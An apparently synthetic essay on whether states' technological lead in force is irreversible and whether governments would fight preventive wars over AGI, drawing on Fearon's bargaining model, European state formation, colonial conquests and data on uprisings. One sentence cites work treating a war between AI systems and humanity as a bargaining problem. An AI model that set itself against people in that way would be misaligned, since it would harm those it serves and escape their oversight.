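# Technology and the power of states: whether their lead can be reversed, and whether they would go to war over a decisive technology

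## The two questions, and why a coming shift in power can lead to war

Military technologies such as gunpowder, armoured warships, nuclear weapons and now artificial intelligence (AI) affect the balance of power between a state and the people it governs, and between a state and its rivals. This raises two questions. Has technology given states a lead in force that people, armed groups and companies can no longer reverse? And would a government go to war to obtain a decisive technology, or to deny it to a rival? A technology is decisive in this sense if governments expect it to let its holder impose terms on rivals who lack it. The two questions overlap because a government that arms itself against rivals usually ends up better armed against its own population as well.

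### Three claims about a point of no return

A point of no return is the point after which those who are behind in power cannot take back the lead, even if they act together. The phrase can cover three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that states have become so well armed and so well informed that no popular movement, armed group or company can check them. Evidence that broad, united and well-supplied movements still lost, and lost more often as state technology improved, would support it. Cases in which soldiers refused orders need to be considered separately, because a regime that falls that way still depended on people to use its weapons, and machines that replaced those people could change the outcome. Victories over a modern army that stayed loyal would count against the claim, as would cases in which a company withheld something a government needed and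 the government gave way.

Another claim is that no government can give up a technology, because its rivals would keep it. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two arrested partners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the American research institute RAND, applies this model to the United States and China and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Each country could push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. But RAND also allows that both governments might judge the dangers of speed greater than the gains of being first. Governments that wanted to stop a weapons programme but continued out of fear would be evidence for the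 claim. A state that gave up a weapon its rivals kept, and came to no harm, would be evidence against it, as would an agreement that all sides could verify and did keep.

The most far-reaching claim is that one state has moved so far ahead that the others cannot catch it. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance of such a lead above 50% for a country that alone develops superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By definition, other countries could then no longer hold the leader to treaties it had signed earlier. The figure is one writer's judgement, and it cannot be tested directly because no superintelligence exists. History offers indirect evidence from earlier technological monopolies, periods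 in which only one state had a given technology. The evidence includes how long these monopolies lasted and whether rivals closed the gap by research, theft or alliance. Even a monopoly that lasted for decades would count against the claim if its holder could not use it to make other states obey.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Every state might have an unbreakable hold on its own population while none could dominate its neighbours. And if a state cannot give up a technology for fear of its rivals, those rivals must be able to keep up, which means that its lead can be closed. Evidence of quick imitation therefore supports the claim that states cannot give up the technology, but undermines the claim that nobody can close the leader's advantage.

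### Kinds of war over a technology

A government might fight to obtain a technology, by seizing the ships, factories, materials or specialists that embody it. It might fight to deny the technology to a rival, by destroying those things before the rival can use them. Or a state that already leads might fight to exploit its lead while it lasts, or to stop others from catching up. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the AGI race, also distinguishes a state whose competitor is about to win from a state that has won and faces challengers. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for a war to prevent one.

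A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack comes when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike. Writing on AI often blurs the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive war" for an attack to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence. By the usual definition that attack is preventive, because it is a response to the power the adversary would gain later.

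*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone, and repeated dealings do not help because the loser of the first round is dead. Between states, the pressure to attack first depends on how much a first strike improves the odds of winning. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if it defends. If that difference of 0.2 exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, at least one side will gain by attacking, however the disputed goods are divided.

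Fearon doubts that such an extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, they did not think war was better than any agreement diplomats could reach; they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks preventive motives are more common and more important, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's sweeping claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

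### Why a bargain should exist, and why it can fail

War is harder to explain than it first seems, because it destroys things that both sides want. If a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then war is worth 0.5 to that state and 0.3 to its rival. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war. Saying that a government fought because it expected to gain more than it lost therefore doesn't explain the war, since such a deal would have brought the gains without the losses.

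Fearon finds two convincing reasons why governments miss such deals. One is private information, since a government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rivals do and has a motive to exaggerate both. AI may make this worse. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellites can pick out tanks and help to estimate a data centre's capacity, but it is much harder for outsiders to learn which algorithms run inside. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining account to a conflict between AI systems and people, and also stresses how hard AI capabilities are to measure.

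The other reason is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. This can lead to war even when neither state is unusually greedy and both agree on who is stronger today and who will be stronger in ten years. The rising state would gladly promise moderation in return for being left alone while it is weak. But once it has grown, no court can hold it to that promise, and it will demand whatever its new strength allows. In Fearon's account, the leaders of the declining state therefore attack because they fear the peace they will have to accept later, even if they would never be invaded. He gives the war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States next, but its control over oil supplies would have given it more bargaining power.

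A third possible explanation for war, a prize that cannot be divided, is really a form of commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that two states could always award such a prize by lottery, with the same odds as war and none of the destruction, if the loser would accept the result. He traces several kinds of war to one mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power is coming and one side can get more by force now than its rival can credibly promise it later. Pre-emptive war also fits, because a state that holds back gives its enemy the advantage of striking first.

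Powell also describes Fearon's later finding that states bargaining over a source of power, such as territory, can avoid war by conceding it in small pieces, provided that each piece changes the military odds only slightly. The risk of war rises when a single concession changes the odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. A weapon that is useless until it works is also more likely to change the odds suddenly than gradually.

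### When the declining state attacks

Fearon's model turns this reasoning into a test. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p now, but falls by Δ next period and stays there. Both states value a payoff next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so receiving 1 every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c per period, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

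If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(p − c)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, the most that the rising state can do for it is to hand over the entire prize this period, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, p − Δ − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ).

Fighting beats waiting when the value of fighting is the larger of the two, which simplifies to

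**δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c.**

The left side is the present value of everything the declining state will lose as its power falls. The right side is what it gives up by attacking now, which is the difference between the whole prize, which a frightened rival might concede this period, and the p − c that war would bring. Fearon writes the condition as δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift and c_B is a one-time cost of war. Setting p₁ = 1 − p, p₂ = 1 − p + Δ and c_B(1 − δ) = c turns his version into the one above.

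With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, three cases come out as follows.

| Cost of war (c) | Fall in chance of winning (Δ) | δΔ/(1 − δ) | 1 − p + c | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.8 | attack |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.05 | no attack |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 | −44 | 1 | no attack |

When the losses from war are small, a fall of only about 0.056 makes the declining state indifferent between attacking and not attacking, because the fall is permanent and the state cares a good deal about the future. In the bottom row, the losses from war are five times the value of the prize in every period, as they might be in a nuclear war, and the same large fall no longer leads to an attack.

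The inequality needs a correction for that row, because it holds only while c is no greater than p − Δ. Above that level, fighting later would leave the declining state worse off than giving up everything, so the rising state can take everything. Waiting is then worth 1 to the declining state, and the condition for war becomes p − c > 1 − δ. With c = 5, the left side is −4.4 and the right side is 0.1, so the declining state still keeps the peace, even though it will later lose everything.

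However, governments are more likely to take a step that risks nuclear war than to choose one outright. Suppose that an attack costs 0.1 if it stays conventional and 5 if it goes nuclear. With a coming fall of 0.3, the declining state still gains by attacking if it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 8 per cent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think that either government might take such a risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. AGI could also change the cost of war, though contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025)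 disagree about whether it would alter the nuclear balance at all.

The model's assumptions are strong. Each state acts as a single person, is indifferent to risk as such and knows all the numbers. The shift comes in one step, and victory removes the rival's threat for good, whereas an attack that only delays a rival's project gains less. The rising state also makes all the demands, and this assumption affects the result more than it seems to. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a share d of the prize. Very patient states then fight when the fall in power, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the fall has to exceed about 0.11. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no fall is large enough to make them fight. In Fearon's version, by contrast, an almost perfectly patient state would fight over any lasting fall. The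 results differ because a state that makes the offers keeps what peace saves, which makes up for some of its decline.

The same arithmetic applies to a leader whose technological monopoly is about to end. It too is a declining state, and its chance of winning today is unusually high. With p at 0.9 and c at 0.1, a fall of little more than 0.02 is enough. A state that wants to stop a rival's breakthrough has to fight with existing weapons against an enemy that also has them, so its p is lower and its c probably higher. That would fit Burdette and Demelash's ranking, though a leader's c stays low only if its new technology protects it from retaliation.

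Powell adds a motive for war that does not require a shift in power. Holding off a rival indefinitely costs money, and if that costs more than the expected cost of a war to remove the rival, a state may prefer the war. President Eisenhower considered this reasoning about the Soviet Union in 1953.

### What doubt about the technology changes

Governments facing a new technology do not know Δ, so the test uses the expected fall, which is the size of the fall multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose that a rival's project would cut the declining state's chance of winning by 0.3 but has one chance in ten of working. The expected fall is 0.03, the left side of the inequality drops from 2.7 to 0.27, and the declining state waits. But in the example where war does little damage, the declining state should attack if it gives the project more than about a 19 per cent chance of success.

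There is doubt of this kind about AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely. It also notes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency may lower the risk of preventive war, whatever its other dangers.

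This uncertainty may not last. Rendall and colleagues consider an attack especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, because the state falling behind would then be more certain of suffering the full loss of power. Powell similarly argues that Britain became readier to fight in the late 1930s as it grew surer that Hitler was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and that uncertainty about his aims did not cause it to go to war. But uncertainty can also be dangerous while it lasts. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could enter a crisis each believing that it would win.

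A rising state can try to reduce the expected fall. Fearon notes that it may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could do something comparable by committing not to trample its adversaries with powerful AI. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them, making a credible promise would be difficult and might require great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, even partial reassurance might keep their fears below the level at which they would start a preventive war. The inequality gives some support to this distinction, because a half-believed promise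 can matter a great deal to a state close to the threshold for war but very little to one far above it.

### Misjudgement and domestic motives

Real leaders misjudge their rivals and have their own positions to protect, and Fearon accepts that both matter. He knows of no clear case in which a leader saw an adversary stand firm in a crisis and concluded that the adversary must be militarily stronger than expected, though rational leaders should reason this way if private information about strength were often important. Errors of judgement may therefore explain more of the disagreement about who would win than private information does.

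Domestic motives can lead a state into a war that leaves the country worse off than a settlement would. Powell models a faction that wants to stay in power. Suppose that it receives four fifths of the state's income while in office and one fifth when out, and that it has an even chance of staying in office after a peaceful settlement but a nine in ten chance after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the whole prize is worth 1, the best settlement the other side would accept is worth 0.64 to the country, and war is worth 0.54. But the faction can expect 0.32 from the settlement and 0.40 from the war, so it fights. Its domestic opponents would pay it to keep the peace, but it could not trust them to keep paying once they were in office.

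*War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what tips a particular dispute into fighting is as hard to explain as why a coin lands heads. Fearon's own reading of 1914 is compatible with this. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own.

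So the model is poor at forecasting individual wars, but it does better at explaining what pushes governments towards them. The explanation holds even when leaders misjudge, because they act on the values of p, Δ and c that they believe. An exaggerated fear of a rival's project therefore has the same effect as a justified one. If the model is right, attacks should be more frequent where leaders expect a large and lasting fall in power and think they can still win without heavy losses, and researchers can look for this pattern in the statistics on nuclear programmes. The model also explains why a government can be attacked over a weapon that it has not yet built and sincerely does not mean to use, which explanations based on aggression or folly leave out.

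## How states gained their lead in force, 1400 to 1945

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor in control of its own armed force. In 1400 few European rulers had such control. Great lords kept castles and bands of armed retainers, and Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, points out that a king needed these lords to fight his wars even though they were also his rivals. By the late eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent professional armies far stronger than any other armed force in their territories. Historians still disagree about how much of this change was due to new weapons.

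### Siege guns, armies and taxes

A castle protected its owner because it cost so much to capture. In the early fourteenth century, the French writer Pierre Dubois observed that a siege could last a year and cost a king more than the place was worth, so the stronger side often settled for poor terms. Cannon changed little at first. An English army with many large guns battered Rouen for almost six months in 1418 and 1419, but hunger forced the town to surrender.

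*The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993) dates the change to the 1420s and 1430s and attributes it to several improvements in artillery that reinforced one another. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrel from 1–1.5 times the width of the ball to three times or more, so the powder pushed the ball for longer and it struck harder. Gunners no longer had to seal each shot with wet mud and wait for it to dry, so they could fire more often. Powder makers began to mix their ingredients wet and dry them into grains, which burned much faster. Cheaper iron and more practised gunsmiths cut the price of cannon by about a third. Harfleur held out against the English for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French in 1449 after seventeen days of bombardment.

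Even at the lower price, few lords could afford a siege train. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, lances and other older weapons, and in 1445 Charles VII set up a standing army. Rogers describes a cycle in which central governments used guns to bring outlying regions under their control, taxed those regions, and spent the taxes on more guns and soldiers. He cites an estimate that central governments' real tax revenue per person doubled in western Europe between 1450 and 1500.

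The defence recovered in the early sixteenth century, when engineers designed low earthwork fortresses that could withstand cannon. Besiegers then needed bigger armies for longer. According to *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, wars often became a series of sieges that lasted years and settled little. But the new fortresses were also expensive, and Tilly notes that this favoured states with a larger tax base.

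Tilly argues more broadly that war made states, although rulers never set out to build them. Rulers fought to overcome competitors, and they needed tax collectors, lenders and courts to pay for the fighting. They also had to remove local lords who could resist. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' bands of retainers and tore down their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, but nobles were still raising armies a generation later. By 1715, borrowing for war had raised the French crown's debt to about eighteen times its annual revenue. Taxes that rose in wartime rarely fell back to their old level.

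In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state by the outcome of this process: a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. The definition concerns a right to use force, so a state can meet it without being unbeatable. Even a ruler with the only army in the country had to bargain with the people who paid for it. According to Tilly, rulers conceded legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies where ordinary people vigorously resisted taxes and war.

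### Objections to the military account

Tilly himself rejects the simplest version of the argument, that cannon created large states. He argues that effective artillery came too late to explain their growth, and that new fortifications soon cancelled its advantage. The French sieges that Rogers describes weaken the point about timing but not the one about fortifications. The dates also depend partly on which historian chooses them. Anne Curry complains that scholars define "the military revolution" as they wish and then find it in their own period.

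A more serious objection comes from Abramson (2016), *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, which maps European states from 1100 to 1790. The typical state became smaller over that period, and large states were more likely than small ones to disappear. The average area more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for the rise. Abramson thinks small states survived because they were wealthy. Before mass conscription, a rich city could buy siege guns and hire an army for a season, and in the fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60 per cent greater than France's.

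In reply, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues matched border changes between 1490 and 1790 to records of 346 wars (*War Did Make States*, 2023). Over that period, the chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state rose from 9 to 23 per cent, and states that often fought were much larger than peaceful ones. This is compatible with Abramson's finding, because a few great powers could absorb much of the continent while many small states survived between them. The evidence that war caused the growth is less firm. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. When Cederman and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between countries, they could no longer distinguish the effect of earlier conquests on later gains from zero. Other scholars give more credit to the Catholic Church, or to marriage and inheritance among ruling families.

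This dispute is mainly about the size of states, and it matters less for their control over the people inside them. Abramson counts a community as a state only if it has a clear preponderance of force in its territory, so the small states that survived in his data had also overpowered their local rivals. Whatever the cause, private lords lost their armies, but that does not show that whole populations had become powerless, since the soldiers who would have to suppress a population were drawn from it.

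### Engels on the barricades

In the first half of the nineteenth century, townspeople who rose against their governments fought from barricades, and they often won. In his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels explained why he no longer expected them to. He argued that insurgents had hardly ever beaten troops as one army beats another. They won when soldiers wavered or commanders lost their nerve, and barricades helped mainly by giving the soldiers' loyalty time to weaken. In Paris in February 1848, a civic guard stood between the two sides, and its attitude unsettled the regular troops. In June the guard opposed the rising from the start, and the rising failed.

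Engels thought almost every change since 1848 had helped the army. Railways could more than double a city's garrison within 24 hours. The new magazine rifle fired four times as far as the musket of 1848, ten times as fast and ten times as accurately, and a single modern shell could demolish the best barricade. Rebels in 1848 had made their own ammunition from powder and lead, but each type of modern rifle needed its own factory-made cartridge. The long, broad streets of the newer districts gave soldiers a clear field of fire. George Orwell generalised the argument in 1945, writing that expensive weapons favour despotism.

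But part of Engels's argument is political. He expected the middle classes to stay out of any future workers' revolt, so soldiers who had once seen "the people" behind the barricades would now see criminals. He also thought that by 1849 troops could win nine times out of ten by going round barricades through gardens and houses. If so, governments had gained much of their advantage over street fighters before most of the new weapons arrived.

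Engels still thought revolution was possible. He expected street fighting to come later in a revolution, with larger forces that might attack openly. Until then, he wanted German socialists to build up their vote, which had grown from 102,000 in 1871 to almost 1.8 million. The version printed in 1895 left out his phrase about keeping the party's strength intact "until the decisive day", which made him look more peaceful than he was. Engels also recalled that Christians had filled whole legions of the Roman army while the empire still treated them as subversives. Germany had conscription, so readers there could draw the parallel with socialist workers in the army.

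Two Russian revolutions fit his account well. In December 1905, workers in Moscow built barricades. Strikers had failed to stop the railway from St Petersburg, and the government used it to bring in a Guards regiment that remained loyal. Artillery then shelled the main rebel district until resistance ended.

In March 1917, strikes and protests over bread spread through Petrograd, the Russian capital. On 11 March troops obeyed orders to fire and killed dozens of demonstrators. Overnight, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment decided not to do so again, and the next morning they mutinied. By evening tens of thousands of men from the garrison had joined them. The tsar sent a general with troops from the front, but they never reached the city, and the tsar abdicated on 15 March. Later that year, railway workers held up the trains carrying General Kornilov's soldiers towards Petrograd, so commanders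 could not always rely on the railways to move their troops.

The Russian state still had plenty of machine guns in March 1917, but it lost because its soldiers stopped using them on its behalf. This agrees with Engels's view of how insurrections win, but counts against any claim that modern weapons alone had made governments safe from revolt. The circumstances were unusual, however, because the Petrograd garrison was full of wartime recruits, many of whom dreaded being sent to the front.

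Ireland is a better test of what rebels can do when soldiers stay loyal. In April 1916, republicans seized buildings in Dublin, but the British army brought in reinforcements and artillery and forced them to surrender within a week. From 1919 the Irish Republican Army avoided such battles. Small groups of its members ambushed police and soldiers, then hid among sympathisers. In 1921 the British government agreed to a truce and then to a treaty that gave most of Ireland self-government. It could have sent more troops, but judged that victory would not be worth it. Engels's argument about firepower applies much more to rebels who hold a street than to those who leave before the army arrives. The outcome also depends on how much killing a government will accept. German forces crushed the Warsaw rising of 1944 after 63 days, and well over 100,000 civilians died.

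### Technological leads used for conquest

European governments often had a much larger lead over opponents outside Europe. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru look like the clearest examples, and some writers now use them as an analogy for AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and a force of 168 captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa.

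Historians disagree about how much weapons contributed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), attributes much of the Spanish success to steel swords, armour and horses, together with disease. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), puts more weight on disease and on divisions among the native peoples, and thinks that steel swords mattered more than guns or horses. The course of the Mexican war supports Restall on the main point. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, despite his technical advantages. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed its new ruler. When Cortés returned, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war,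 and peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined him. Steel and horses kept small Spanish forces alive and made them valuable allies, but the Spaniards could not have conquered either empire alone.

Britain's technical advantage mattered more in the First Opium War (1839–1842). The East India Company's iron steamship *Nemesis* reached the Chinese coast in late 1840. It carried two heavy guns but needed less than six feet of water, so it could go up rivers where large sailing warships could not, and it could tow other vessels against wind and current. In January 1841 one of its rockets blew up a Chinese war junk near Canton. The next year, a British fleet with several steamers went up the Yangtze and cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government then agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain's lead was decisive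 in that it let Britain impose terms, but Britain did not try to rule China, which would have been far more expensive.

At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. It had machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats, while many of its opponents charged across open ground with spears and swords. But better weapons had not guaranteed victory earlier. The same Sudanese movement had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885. Kitchener supplied his army by building a railway across the desert. Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle, put the cost of the whole campaign at less than two and a half million pounds, about half of it for railways.

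Two years before Omdurman, an African army beat a European one. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles and cannon from European suppliers, including Italy. When the Italians tried to impose a protectorate, he met their force of fewer than 20,000 at Adwa on 1 March 1896 with perhaps 100,000 men, most of whom had firearms. Italy lost about 6,000 dead, including African soldiers in its service, and recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Ethiopian losses were also heavy, but the army's firearms removed the kind of advantage that Kitchener had in Sudan, so Menelik could win with his larger force.

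Japan went further and learned to make the new weapons. American steamships had forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, and Western governments soon obtained unequal treaties. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government built arsenals, hired foreign instructors and introduced conscription. Its conscripts defeated a samurai rebellion in 1877, so an army built against foreign threats also strengthened the government's hold at home. Japan then defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and annexed Korea in 1910. China had bought modern weapons too, including two German-built battleships larger than any Japanese ship, but it still lost the war of 1894–95. Training, supply and a government able to coordinate them mattered as well as the weapons.

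These cases suggest that a technological lead was most likely to end in conquest when the gap was large, the technology spread slowly and the war was cheap for the attacker. All three conditions held in Sudan. At Adwa the gap was small because Ethiopia could buy rifles, and Italy was unwilling to pay for a longer war after its defeat. Japan had time to catch up because the powers that threatened it wanted trade more than territory. These conditions are a rough guide at best because they come from a handful of famous wars.

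They also help to explain why no European state used its new weapons to subdue the others. Another industrial power could catch up within a few years, while an opponent without factories could remain behind for decades. France adopted the first military rifle to use smokeless powder in 1886, and Germany had its own two years later.

An opponent that caught up by buying weapons could fall behind again. Italy invaded Ethiopia a second time in 1935, using mustard gas and hundreds of aircraft. Ethiopia had almost no air force and could not build one, and Italian troops entered its capital in May 1936.

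## Whether people, armed groups or companies can still check a state, 1945 to 2026

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* drew a general rule from contrasts like the one between Ethiopia's rifles and Italy's aircraft. Orwell wrote that ordinary people have a chance against their rulers when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, and that despotism tends to follow when it is expensive or hard to make. He classed muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical ones. He thought the atomic bomb might have ended the centralised police state if it had been as easy to make as a bicycle, but only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort. He therefore expected two or three huge states that could not conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one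 another, and would rule over people with no power left to revolt.

The political scientist John Herz saw nuclear weapons as a threat to the state itself. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that the meaning and function of the nation-state, the "basic protective unit" of world politics, had become doubtful. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains that, for Herz, territory had given the modern state a "hard shell", behind which a ruler could coerce his own subjects while keeping other rulers out. Blockade, propaganda and air raids had already weakened this protection, and nuclear weapons bypassed it.

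Eleven years later, Herz (1968), in *The Territorial State Revisited*, took some of this back. According to Stirk, he called the earlier essay somewhat rash and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality", such as long-range missiles making military bases on foreign soil less important. But he thought it was almost too late for territorial states to recover, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than world government.

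Orwell and Herz disagree less than they seem to, because Orwell was mainly concerned with a state's power over its subjects and Herz with its ability to keep out foreign attack. A government that cannot stop a missile may still be able to arrest anyone it likes. Orwell has so far been right that the nuclear powers would avoid all-out war with one another, but he was wrong about revolt. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and gave up Algeria in 1962, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had tens of thousands of warheads. Nuclear weapons are nearly useless to a ruler who wants to go on governing a city in revolt. Rifles, informers, cameras and obedient police matter far more for control at home.

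### Uprisings

The best-known figures on revolts come from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a country's leadership or win independence. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts, and as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded outright.

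The nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s and have done much worse since 2010.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average peak participation, as a share of the population | Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | above 40% | 2% | 30–35% |
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% | 30–35% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 1.3% | more than half |

Armed campaigns have succeeded even less often. Their success rate has been falling since the 1970s, and only 8 per cent have succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Ash Center says on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. But it gives no method for this figure, and a movement for democracy is not the same as a campaign to remove a ruler.

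Chenoweth's explanation for the fall has changed since 2020, when Chenoweth put most of the blame on the movements. They had become smaller, and organisers relied too much on street marches, which are easy to call through social media, and too little on strikes, which hurt a government more. Violent fringes also gave governments an excuse for repression, and governments often sent agents to provoke them. Chenoweth doubted that regimes had become harder to bring down, because observers tend to call a regime immovable until it falls, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan.

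By 2025 attention had shifted to how governments defeat these campaigns. Chenoweth said in a talk, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), that armed and unarmed campaigns were both losing ground at a rate unseen in a hundred years, which suggests that their opponents have become better at defeating them. Governments have concentrated on keeping their own forces loyal. They teach recruits that protesters offering flowers are working for foreign enemies, pay off the ruler's inner circle, and divide the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread. They also purge or jail officers they suspect, and leave some of the violence to men in plain clothes. Some bring in outside forces. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) gives the example of Saudi troops in Bahrain, where an uprising failed although more than 3.5 per cent of the population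 took part. Activists had come to treat that level of participation as a guarantee of success.

The later explanation also covers the armed campaigns, whereas smaller marches cannot explain why guerrillas lose more often. But technology can be only part of the explanation. Armed revolt began to decline decades before digital surveillance, and many rebel groups lost their weapons and money when Cold War sponsorship ended. Greater brutality doesn't seem to explain the trend. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's work on repression, reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent before, but that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less frequent.

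The success rate may also have fallen because more of the campaigns were hopeless from the start. Organisers launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth rejected this explanation because armed revolts were becoming both rarer and less successful, but that is a reason to reject it only for armed revolts. Because there were so many more nonviolent campaigns, the number of governments that fell may hardly have changed.

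In three well-known cases, the outcome depended on whether the security forces would shoot at protesters. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces did not fire, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. In Beijing that spring, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese leadership replaced him and sent in other units, which killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. In Serbia in 2000, according to Chenoweth, the police pretended not to hear the order to shoot. Activists heard the order on stolen walkie-talkies and knew they had won when the police did not fire.

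The governments that fell in 2024 and 2025 lost power in much the same way. In Bangladesh, the UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests of July and August 2024, and that security forces killed most of them. Army commanders then decided that their soldiers would not fire on crowds to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. In Nepal, police killed 19 protesters on 8 September 2025, days after the government had blocked 26 social media platforms. The prime minister resigned the next day while crowds burned the parliament building, and the army helped negotiate an interim government. Syria's rulers had survived an uprising in 2011 by turning it into a civil war, with Russian and Iranian help. When rebels advanced from the north-west in late November 2024, badly paid conscripts abandoned their positions, Russia and Iran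 sent little help, and Damascus fell in less than two weeks.

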